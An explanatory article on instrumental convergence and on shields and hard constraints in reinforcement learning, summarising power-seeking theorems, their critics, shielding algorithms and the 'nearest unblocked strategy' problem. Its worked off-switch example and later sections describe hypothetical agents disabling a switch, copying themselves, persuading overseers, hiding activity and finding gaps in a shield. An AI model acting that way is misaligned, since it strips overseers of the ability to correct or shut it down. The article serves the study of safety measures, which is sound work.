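# Hard constraints on actions and shielding as a defence against instrumental convergence

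## What are convergent instrumental strategies, and where can they be stopped?

In artificial intelligence research, an instrumental strategy is a course of action that is valuable only because it helps reach a goal. Common examples are avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and protecting one's goals from change. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same instrumental strategies are useful for many different goals, so that even an agent with a harmless task, such as sorting parcels, could have a reason to keep its operators from turning it off. One proposed defence is a hard constraint, which removes actions from those the agent can execute, whatever reward they would bring. The actions it leaves available in a given situation are called admissible actions.

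The stronger the tendency towards these strategies, the more such a limit has to prevent. Researchers have debated the strength of this tendency largely in the formal language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a warehouse robot might be its position, its battery level and the parcels' locations. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action, then the states, actions, probabilities and rewards together form a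 Markov decision process.

To compare policies, one adds up the rewards they bring, usually counting later rewards for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a policy that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the value

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

or the average of that sum where chance plays a part. A γ near 0 describes a short-sighted agent and a γ near 1 a patient one. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in value. Shutdown usually enters the model as a terminal state: every action taken there leads straight back to it, so an agent that has entered it stays for good. An agent's "goal", in this setting, is nothing more than its reward function, the list of how much each state pays.

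### From thesis to theorem

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the convergence thesis its standard form. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, the preservation of one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both theses hold, an observer who did not know whether a machine's goal was to fetch coffee or to calculate digits of π could still expect it to resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from achieving either goal.

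Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take many reward functions, work out for each how well the agent could do from a given state s, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of an optimal policy, E is the average over reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can choose between two states to stay in, it gets the higher of two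 rewards, which is 2/3 on average.

Those figures depend on how the rewards are drawn, and Turner and colleagues wanted a result that does not. They take any reward function and consider every permutation of its rewards among the states. Suppose that going left leads to a region with certain options, and going right leads to a separate region with a copy of those options and some more. Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better. Left is therefore strictly better in no more of the permutations than right is. Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. It means that right does at least as well as left in at least half of the permutations, including ties.

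Their result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent seeks the lasting situation that gives the highest average reward, and shutdown is only one of many. If one of four end states, shutdown and three others, has a reward of 10 and the rest have 0, the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three of the four possible placements. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but varying the reward function. Staying alive tends to be optimal even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's real score, because being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while survival leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach.

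The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes with the right symmetries, and real training rarely produces optimal policies. It counts permutations without weighting them by how likely a designer would be to choose them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would hoard resources at the expense of others. They also show that an action leading to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment they construct, one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. They caution that none of this proves that a superintelligent agent would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirement of optimality. It relies instead on the decision procedure being "retargetable", meaning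 roughly that changing a parameter such as the reward function redirects its choices.

### Useful to have, or rational to pursue?

Bostrom's statement infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it, and much of the philosophical criticism targets this step. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help most people reach their ends, but few people set out to become one because the attempt takes years and may fail. Likewise, it would be irrational for an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and amass resources on the way. Whether a strategy is worth pursuing depends on the time and resources it takes, its risks and the alternatives.

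Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and calculates which choices instrumental rationality would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and keeping more choices for later, but no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the part of his result that agrees with Bostrom, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

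Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power may help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and that many agents may pursue some power without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. A forecast of catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that many agents would go that far. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor.

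Thorstad has three objections to the theorem itself. One is that it addresses the wrong step. The fact that an agent would resist shutdown matters a great deal if the agent already intends harm, but it does not show that the agent would set out to do harm.

He also describes a variant of the model in which a large network of harmless states, "Dreamland", replaces the single shutdown state. An agent can move freely about Dreamland but never leave it, and each state in it stands for something like counting sheep. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, the danger has an easy technical fix. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one, then the number of states was never good evidence about what the agent would do. Any argument that counts states faces this dilemma, because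 the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns the shuffling of values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could, on paper, have had the two numbers the other way round, but that doesn't mean they ever came close to having those values. Upbringing and training select some values over others, and we can't learn about that selection by counting permutations.

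This last objection seems the most damaging to the theorem as a forecast, but it does less damage to the case for hard constraints. A rule against tampering with an off switch is worth having if some agents in some deployments would gain by tampering, so the case for it doesn't depend on claims about most possible goals or the fate of humanity.

### A qualified defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, the 2024 working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He uses decision trees rather than reinforcement learning. In a decision tree, an agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. On his account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He represents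 ignorance of the agent's goals by a random utility function, drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and allows any pattern of preferences. An agent with such a function is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

The strength of the conclusion depends on what "wider" means. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it, though not certain to. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. With some idealisation, survival meets at least the first condition, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing.

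Most real choices, however, remove some options while adding others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what random agents do. The choice in his proof can be illustrated with four outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 has an expected value of 1 on the first path and 5/6 on the second, so it takes the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 and 1/2, so it takes the second. No ranking of the two paths by power would predict both choices.

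Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence has the most predictive value when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is attractive under almost any goal. It may have little predictive value when power is hard to acquire and shared among many parties. He does not claim that real systems have anything like random goals. A more recent reply to Gallow, *The Veto Variable* (2026), does not rely on a distribution over goals. It treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. It concedes that this establishes an incentive but, without a magnitude, does not predict what the agent will do.

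### The off-switch example

The off-switch example is invented, and its numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent gets a reward of 10 if it completes a job, but there is a probability of 0.5 that its overseer switches it off first, in which case it gets 0. The agent can simply work and accept that risk. It can also disable the switch, which subtracts 1 from its reward, run a copy of itself elsewhere, which subtracts 2, or persuade the overseer not to press the switch, which subtracts 3. The example assumes that each of these three actions makes completion certain.

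| Course of action | Chance of completion | Cost | Worth if the job pays 10 | Worth if the job pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Run a copy elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Persuade the overseer | 1 | 3 | 7 | 17 |

Plain work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and disabling the switch is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximises expected reward disables the switch. Doubling the reward for the job keeps the ranking the same and widens the gap between these two options from 4 to 9. In general, if the job's reward is R, plain work is worth R/2 and the other three options are worth R − 1, R − 2 and R − 3. The order among those three depends only on the amounts subtracted, and plain work comes last whenever R is above 6. These results don't depend on what the job is, so the example illustrates the convergence thesis on a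 small scale.

The same arithmetic illustrates the critics' points. If the chance of a switch-off were below 0.1 instead of 0.5, the agent would lose more by disabling the switch than it gained, and plain work would be best. Gallow warns about losses of this kind. The ranking also assumes that being off is worth 0 to the agent. If it were worth more than 8, because the agent's reward gave that much weight to the overseer's decision, plain work would again be best. Thorstad in effect argues that competent training might well produce agents of this kind, whereas the example assumes that it has not.

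### Three places to intervene

Designers who want the agent to just do its work can change the reward, the dispositions that training produces, or the actions the agent can take.

A change to the reward is usually a penalty, a negative term for an unwanted action. The penalty lowers the 9 in the table, but the agent can still disable the switch, and will if the reduced value is still the highest available. Training changes the policy, with the aim that the agent reliably chooses plain work even though tampering is still possible and, according to the table, still earns a higher reward.

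A hard constraint removes an action from the agent's options without changing the action's value. Disabling the switch, for example, is no longer admissible, whether it would have had a value of 9 or 9,000. In reinforcement learning, a shield typically enforces the constraint by standing between the agent and the environment and letting only admissible actions through.

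## How does a shield decide which actions to allow?

A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. If a shield checked only whether the next action would take the car over, it would step in too late for any action to help. Most of the work in building a shield is therefore identifying in advance the states from which the agent can still avoid disaster.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the cliff example to introduce a technique from formal methods, the field that proves mathematically how systems will behave. Before the agent starts to learn, they compute the shield from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment, without using the reward.

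### From a rule to a set of actions

A safety specification states formally what must never happen. Any violation shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety specification, but "the robot eventually delivers the parcel" is not, because a robot that is a year late might still deliver it. The simplest safety specifications are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the agent reaches. Others depend on what happened earlier, such as the rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

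Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G stands for "always", so G(level < 100) means the level stays below 100 at every step. Software can translate the formula into a safety automaton, a machine that reads observations and actions one by one and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. Its other states record as much of the past as the rule requires. An invariant requires no memory, so one state besides the error state is enough. The valve rule needs several to count the seconds since the last change.

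The model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, can be much coarser than the environment. For a water tank, it might track the level in whole litres and ignore the temperature. It doesn't have to contain probabilities, only which observations can follow which actions. It may include events that never happen in reality, but it must include every event that can happen.

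The next step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment supplies an observation and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches an error state. Treating the environment as an opponent requires the agent's plan to work whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can guarantee a win.

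The standard way to find this region is to delete states in rounds, and Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, give a compact version of the procedure. For any set of states S, let

CPre(S) = the states with at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in S.

The algorithm starts with every state that does not itself break the rule. It then removes the states that are not in CPre of the current set, meaning those where no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set. Removing a state can leave others without such an action, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. With finitely many states, it always finishes, and the remaining states are the winning region. In a state of the winning region, an action is admissible if all its possible outcomes are also in the region.

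In a simple example, an agent can be in four states, A, B, C and X, and the specification forbids only X. At A, the agent can stay or move to B. At B, it can return to A or move to C. From C, every action leads to X. The procedure starts with the set A, B and C. The first round removes C because every action there leaves the set. The second round removes nothing because A and B each have an action that stays within the remaining set. The winning region is therefore A and B. The shield allows both actions at A, but only the return to A at B. It blocks the move to C, even though the specification doesn't forbid C, because an agent at C can't avoid X.

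Now suppose B is icy, so an agent trying to return to A occasionally slips to C instead. Neither action at B is now certain to keep the agent in the set, so the second round deletes B as well. At A, only staying put is still allowed. The result is the same whether the agent slips once in ten attempts or once in a million, because the game has no probabilities.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield derived from it stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring 94 litres to 100. When the level gets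 too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain out during the three seconds the valve must stay closed. Both limits are calculated from the rules and the flow rates, not written into the specification.

Some designers prefer to skip this calculation because it takes exponentially more computation as the state and action spaces gain dimensions. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) have the user list which actions are unsafe in which kinds of state, and the shield looks up each proposed action in that list. The user then has to look ahead and notice that sliding at B is fatal. If they list only the actions at C, the shield has no safe action to allow when the agent gets there. Politowicz and colleagues don't require a complete list, because they expect the agent to generalise from the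 cases it contains. That may save a lot of work in practice, but safety in the omitted cases then depends on what the agent has learned.

### Offering a list or replacing a choice

Once the designers know which actions are admissible, they can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of admissible actions at each step and lets it pick one. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent picks and replaces it if it is inadmissible. The proposed action, which the policy selects, can then differ from the executed action, which reaches the environment.

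A list of allowed actions interferes less with the agent's preferences, since the agent picks the best action on the list. But the agent must be able to take the list as input. Replacing disallowed actions also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain or inspect, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

The theory does not determine which action the shield should substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any fixed admissible action. They also propose that the agent rank several actions, such as its top three, and that the shield execute the highest-ranked admissible one. Corsi and colleagues choose the admissible action closest to the proposed one, but note that this may not be the best choice in the long run. For example, a robot that proposes a hard left turn near a wall might be given a slightly gentler left turn at every step, when turning right would have got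 it past the wall.

Under either arrangement, the environment and the shield together form a new Markov decision process. Learning algorithms that converge to an optimal policy in such processes therefore still converge, now to the best policy that the shield allows. The proof requires that the agent can observe any internal state that affects the shield's decisions, and that the shield follows a fixed rule when it replaces an action.

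### What the guarantee covers

If the agent starts in the winning region and the assumptions below hold, no sequence of events breaks the specification, and at least one action is admissible at every step. This is true from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random, for as long as the shield is in place. The proof uses no property of the agent, so the guarantee applies equally to an incompetent agent and to a very capable one with a strong incentive to reach X.

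Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action would carry a risk of violation whatever the agent did afterwards. This minimum depends on the abstraction, because a vaguer one is consistent with more environments and the shield has to block more actions to be safe in all of them.

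The first assumption is that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues count any play in which the environment departs from the abstraction as won by the agent, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. In the water-tank game, they merge all such situations into a "paradise state", from which the agent wins whatever it does. A shield built this way would allow every action once it had observed something the abstraction ruled out. An engineer could add a fallback for this case, but the proof would not cover it.

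The specification also has to match what its designers intend. In the off-switch example, a shield with the rule "the switch is never disabled" would reliably stop the agent from disabling the switch, but would still let it run a copy of itself elsewhere. Some dangers are also hard to express as a formula.

Another condition is complete mediation, a computer security term meaning that every action passes through the checkpoint. This is trivially true in a simulated grid world, because the agent has no other way to act. Much of the shield's guarantee depends on this condition. B belongs to the winning region because a way back to A exists, and the shield will force the agent to take it if the agent proposes to slide. Similarly, a shield that forbids disabling the switch has no reason to keep the agent away from the switch, or from learning how it works, as long as the last step can still be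 blocked. An agent could remain one action away from the forbidden outcome for as long as it operates. If the shield then failed, or the agent found a channel that bypassed it, the earlier restrictions would have left no safety margin.

Finally, the shield needs correct information about the current state, and it must decide before the action takes effect. A shield computed in advance only has to look up its answer. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a shield that calculates while the agent runs may not finish before the agent's next decision. They recommend this approach only where the agent can safely wait or do something similar.

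### Early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues ran early experiments on small, simulated tasks. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stand for at most two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent. The software built the shields from exact models of the grids, taking 2 seconds for one and 0.6 seconds for the other. Only the unshielded agents ever received the negative reward for a violation. In the grid with the opponent, the only agent to find the best path was a shielded one that submitted three ranked actions and was not punished for rejected ones.

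A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. Its shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly before it had rescued any divers. The agent scored about as well as it did without a shield. For the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both learned an optimal policy, but the shielded ones learned it considerably sooner.

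The shielded agents broke no rules, as expected from the proof, so the experiments are more informative about performance, which shielding reduced only slightly or even improved. However, the conditions were favourable because the rules were easy to formulate and the designers either had an exact model or needed only a crude one. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator's memory, a kind of access that few real deployments offer.

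### Allowing a small risk

On the icy version of B, the classical shield confines the agent to A forever, even if a slip is extremely unlikely. Most physical tasks carry some risk of this kind, and in many of them the risk of violation can never be zero. Könighofer and colleagues use a probabilistic shield instead. For each available action, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of breaking the specification within the next k steps. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a threshold δ. The safest action is therefore always allowed, so the agent always has a move.

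Their shield does these calculations while the agent is on its way to its next decision, and it has to consider every move other agents could make in the meantime. They tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake, where analysing all states in advance would have taken a great deal of computation.

The shield can allow fatal actions if k, the number of steps over which it calculates risk, is too small. With k = 1, sliding from B to C has zero risk because the agent is not yet at X one step later, so the shield allows it. Every action at C then leads to X, but the relative threshold still allows the least risky one. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may end up in such situations, and advise choosing a k larger than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions.

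Small risks also add up. Suppose the agent slips with probability 0.01 each time it returns from B, and the threshold is 0.05. The shield checks each trip to B and back separately, so it allows every one. Over a hundred trips, the probability of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study this problem when designers want to keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a fixed limit. In one of their examples, that probability is at least 0.1 under any policy. The agent passes through two states in succession and can take a risky action in each. Taking one risk raises the probability to 0.19, and taking both raises it to 0.271. With a limit of 0.2, the agent may take either risk but not both. A shield that compares each action with the safest one in the same state calculates an increase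 of 0.09 both times, so it allows both risky actions or neither. To allow only one, a shield has to keep track of what the agent has already done.

Memory alone does not solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every policy that already respects it. The proof needs only five states. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to be fatal and exceeds the limit. The shield observes only one room per run. If the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the agent would have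 done in the other room, which the shield cannot observe.

So designers have to give up either guaranteed safety or some of the agent's freedom to act. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield did not see it. It tracks the extra risk taken so far and allows only the safest actions once the next choice would exceed the budget. In the example with two successive risks, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.09. The second would add another 0.081, because the agent gets that far with probability 0.9, so the shield blocks it. In the two-room example, however, each fatal action adds exactly the permitted 0.5, so the shield allows both. A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite about unobserved branches. It is always safe, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues it was about as restrictive as the classical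 shield.

They also define a middle course, the saturated shield, which respects the limit but could not allow any further policy without breaking it. In the coin-toss example, one such shield allows the fatal action in the left room but never in the right. Either room would do, as long as the shield always uses the same one. Heck and colleagues build towards a saturated shield step by step. They start from the classical shield, go through a log of the agent's past decisions, and permit each one if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit. An online variant makes these additions between runs, without a log collected beforehand. Making them during a run is unsafe, even though each shield in the sequence is safe by itself. The shield would add the fatal action for whichever room the agent was in, so over many runs the agent would take both fatal actions.

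The following figures come from their simulation of a delivery drone. The agent maximised reward without regard to safety, and the limit was 0.2.

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | all |
| Classical | 0.000 | 21% |
| Fixed risk threshold per action | 0.240 | nearly all |
| Built between runs | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |

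The fixed threshold had no effect here, and in many of the other tests it either did nothing or acted like the classical shield. The new shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more than the classical one. But when an agent flew the same drone at random, the shields built from experience allowed hardly anything more than the classical shield. All of these shields require a complete model with correct probabilities, whereas the original abstraction only required knowing what could happen.

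### Continuous actions

A robot that chooses a force or a steering angle has infinitely many possible actions, so a shield cannot check them one at a time. Corsi and colleagues divide the states and actions into a grid and apply the deletion procedure to the cells. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead, as Kushwaha and Biron (2025) describe in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. This function, h, is zero or negative in safe states and positive in all others. For a cart that has to stay within 10 metres of the middle of its track, one could try h = p² − 100, where p is the cart's position in metres from the middle.

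At each step the next state has to satisfy

h(next state) ≤ (1 − η) × h(current state)

for a fixed η between 0 and 1. If h is not positive now, it cannot be positive at the next step either, so a system that starts safe stays safe. Kushwaha and Biron call this property forward invariance, and the winning region has it too. The value of η determines how fast the cart may approach the boundary. At p = 8, h is −36. With η = 0.5 the next value may be at most −18, which lets the cart move as far as 9.06 metres. With η = 1 it could go right up to 10, and with η = 0 it could not move outwards at all.

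A filter, which is in effect a post-posed shield, then looks for the action that satisfies this condition and differs least from the proposed one. Under common assumptions about the physics, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

The condition is useful only if there is always an available action that satisfies it. A cart at 9 metres that is rolling outwards at high speed is within the bounds, but its motor may be too weak to stop it in time, which would put it in the same position as the agent at C. A valid barrier function has to take speed into account and exclude such states, just as the deletion procedure removes C. Finding one for a complicated machine is difficult. When engineers train a neural network to approximate the function, the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is in states that the training data did not cover.

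Kushwaha and Biron also distinguish a constraint that holds at every step from a constraint on expected total cost, which many "safe" reinforcement learning methods enforce. A policy can meet a limit on expected cost even if an occasional run is very bad, because many harmless runs bring the average down.

### Too few actions, or none

A shield can satisfy its specification and still make the agent useless. One cause is the worst-case reasoning that ruled out B because of a rare slip. Another is a coarse abstraction, in which a grid cell containing a sliver of wall counts entirely as wall, so the shield may block a corridor the robot could pass through. Corsi and colleagues reduced this effect with a finer grid, but preparation then took 19 minutes instead of about three, for a robot with only three state variables. Könighofer and colleagues add that an over-restrictive shield may prevent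 a learning agent from discovering the best policy.

The agent always has an admissible action inside the winning region, but it might start outside that region, in a state from which no safe course exists. It can also run out of admissible actions when designers combine two shields that are each correct on their own. In an example by Corsi and colleagues, a certain state leads only to f and g. One specification forbids f and the other forbids g, so each shield allows one action but the two together allow none. Designers can fix this by running the deletion procedure again on the combined rules, so that the new shield keeps the agent from entering that state.

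The same difficulty arises when the rules change during operation. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that sees obstacles only when they are close, and so needs a new shield at every step. Each shield treats everything beyond the robot's field of vision as forbidden. If the new shield allows no action from the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old shield until a later one allows an action. They prove that with this method the robot never collides and always has an allowed action, provided that the obstacles stand still.

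Barrier functions leave the agent with no allowed action when nothing it can do satisfies the condition, or when two conditions conflict. Kushwaha and Biron list this among the main open problems of the field. Engineers often add a slack variable, which permits a violation but penalises it, so that the optimisation program always has a solution. The relative threshold of Könighofer and colleagues serves the same purpose. Both methods let the agent keep acting by relaxing the limit, so the constraint is no longer hard when the danger is greatest. The alternative is a default action such as stopping, which helps only if it is safe, and stopping is not safe for a car on a railway crossing.

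An agent that always has an allowed action may still fail to make progress. Corsi and colleagues report that the robot in their simulations sometimes got stuck, which they describe as a known issue with shields. A safety specification only defines what must not happen, so a robot that never moves again complies with it.

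## If one strategy is forbidden, does the agent find another?

A shield can stop an agent from ever taking a particular action, but it does not change the reward that made the action attractive. If other actions lead to the same result, an agent that maximises reward will turn to the best of those. A hard constraint may therefore prevent a dangerous strategy or merely redirect the agent to a similar one, depending on which actions the shield still allows and how good the agent is at finding alternatives among them.

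### Banning one action at a time

In the off-switch example, each ban removes strategies but doesn't change how the agent ranks the rest, so the agent takes the best one left.

| Forbidden | Best remaining strategy | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Disable the switch | 9 |
| Disabling | Run a copy elsewhere | 8 |
| Disabling and copying | Persuade the overseer | 7 |
| Disabling, copying and persuading | Plain work | 5 |

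Each of the first two bans lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but doesn't help the overseer, because the agent is still certain to complete the job. Only the third ban restores the 50% chance that the agent will be switched off.

Designers don't always have to ban every substitute. If the job gives a reward of R, the agent prefers an evasive strategy to plain work only if the strategy reduces that reward by less than R/2, which is 5 in the example. If copying reduced it by 6 and persuading by 7, they would be worth 4 and 3, and a ban on disabling the switch would be enough to make plain work the best choice. But the same ban can fail for a more valuable job. If the reward were 20, copying would be worth 14 and plain work only 10.

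The calculation also assumes that the agent knows all its options. An agent that had never considered copying or persuasion would return to plain work after the first ban. If its developers later gave it more computing power and it discovered copying, the same ban would no longer be enough.

### Lists and invariants

The designers could require that pressing the switch always stops all work on the job, instead of banning actions one by one. This invariant rules out disabling the switch, and it rules out running a copy elsewhere because the copy would keep working after the press. It also excludes methods that nobody thought to list, such as installing a second power supply or hiring another company's agent to finish the job. Persuasion is still allowed, because the invariant holds even if the overseer never presses the switch, so the agent can still get 7.

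A list has to name each forbidden method, whereas an invariant rules out the dangerous result however the agent reaches it. This makes invariants more useful against an agent that searches widely, but harder for the shield to enforce. The shield can easily compare a command with a list of forbidden ones, but it needs a model of another machine to predict whether a file transfer will end with a copy running there. It also has to keep the agent inside the winning region, where the agent can still avoid a violation. If the model omits a cloud account that the agent can use, the shield will let the copy through, so a capable agent would look for gaps like this in the model.

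### When strategies share a bottleneck

One rule can exclude many strategies if they all depend on the same step. By contrast, *CostBench* (2025), a test of how well language-model agents plan, bans tools in the middle of a task but keeps the task solvable. This relies on the assumption that the agent can reach its goal as long as it can still move to some other state.

Menger's theorem, a result from graph theory, makes the idea exact. In a network of states with no direct link from the start to the goal, the smallest number of intermediate states whose removal cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate state. If ten such routes lead to a dangerous outcome, the designers must block at least ten states. If every route passes through the same intermediate state, blocking that state is enough, however many routes the agent considers.

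Shutdown may be a bottleneck of this kind. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that a power-seeking agent will avoid shutdown under nearly every definition of power-seeking. An agent that gathered resources but didn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, since its overseers would turn it off as soon as they noticed. Protecting the off switch would then reduce the danger from many other strategies without a separate rule for each.

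That argument assumes that overseers will notice and respond before the harm is done. The paper also argues that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown won't deceive anyone to avoid it. This is true of an agent with no inclination to resist, but not of one that a shield merely prevents from touching the switch. Such an agent could still gain by hiding what it is doing, because its overseers would then have less reason to shut it down.

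The interface between an agent and the outside world is another possible bottleneck. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) recommends making the outer sandbox, a closed computing environment, as strong as possible, but notes that the interface limits its strength. An AI that can send text messages might convince a human to change the environment for it. A channel that carries only parcel numbers gives the agent far fewer options to search through than one that carries free text.

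### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that if designers forbid the strategy an agent ranks highest, its next choice may well be the most similar strategy that the ban doesn't cover, and that this substitute may be just as harmful.

The article tells an invented story about an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. Once it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and then to developing a drug that isn't on their list. They rule out all forced drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch it goes back to helping with the garbage,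 and all seems well. Eventually it becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The programmers in the story use penalties, but the reasoning also applies to forbidding actions, since neither method changes the criterion that favoured heroin. The quiet period before the end is perhaps the most worrying part, because an agent that behaves well after a patch may have been fixed or may not yet have found the next strategy.

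Arbital names three preconditions. The agent must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that would reach a similar option for the same reason. The domain must be so rich that the designers cannot be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden strategy. And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the richness condition. If a program may not play in the centre, its designers can check every other square and confirm that none is almost equivalent strategically. Chess is too large for such a check, but its rules define exactly which positions count as wins, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches. The water tank from the earlier shielding experiments is closer to these games than to the happiness story, because software can check every state and "overflow" has an exact meaning. As long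 as that shield's assumptions hold, an agent could not get around it by searching harder.

There is some evidence for the pattern in richer domains. Arbital cites people and firms that respond to a new law with practices that barely comply with it. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. One design let damaged warships trade places with fuel tenders in the rear. The organisers changed the rules so that the exchange took longer, but the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Cases like this make the argument plausible, but they don't show how often a patch fails.

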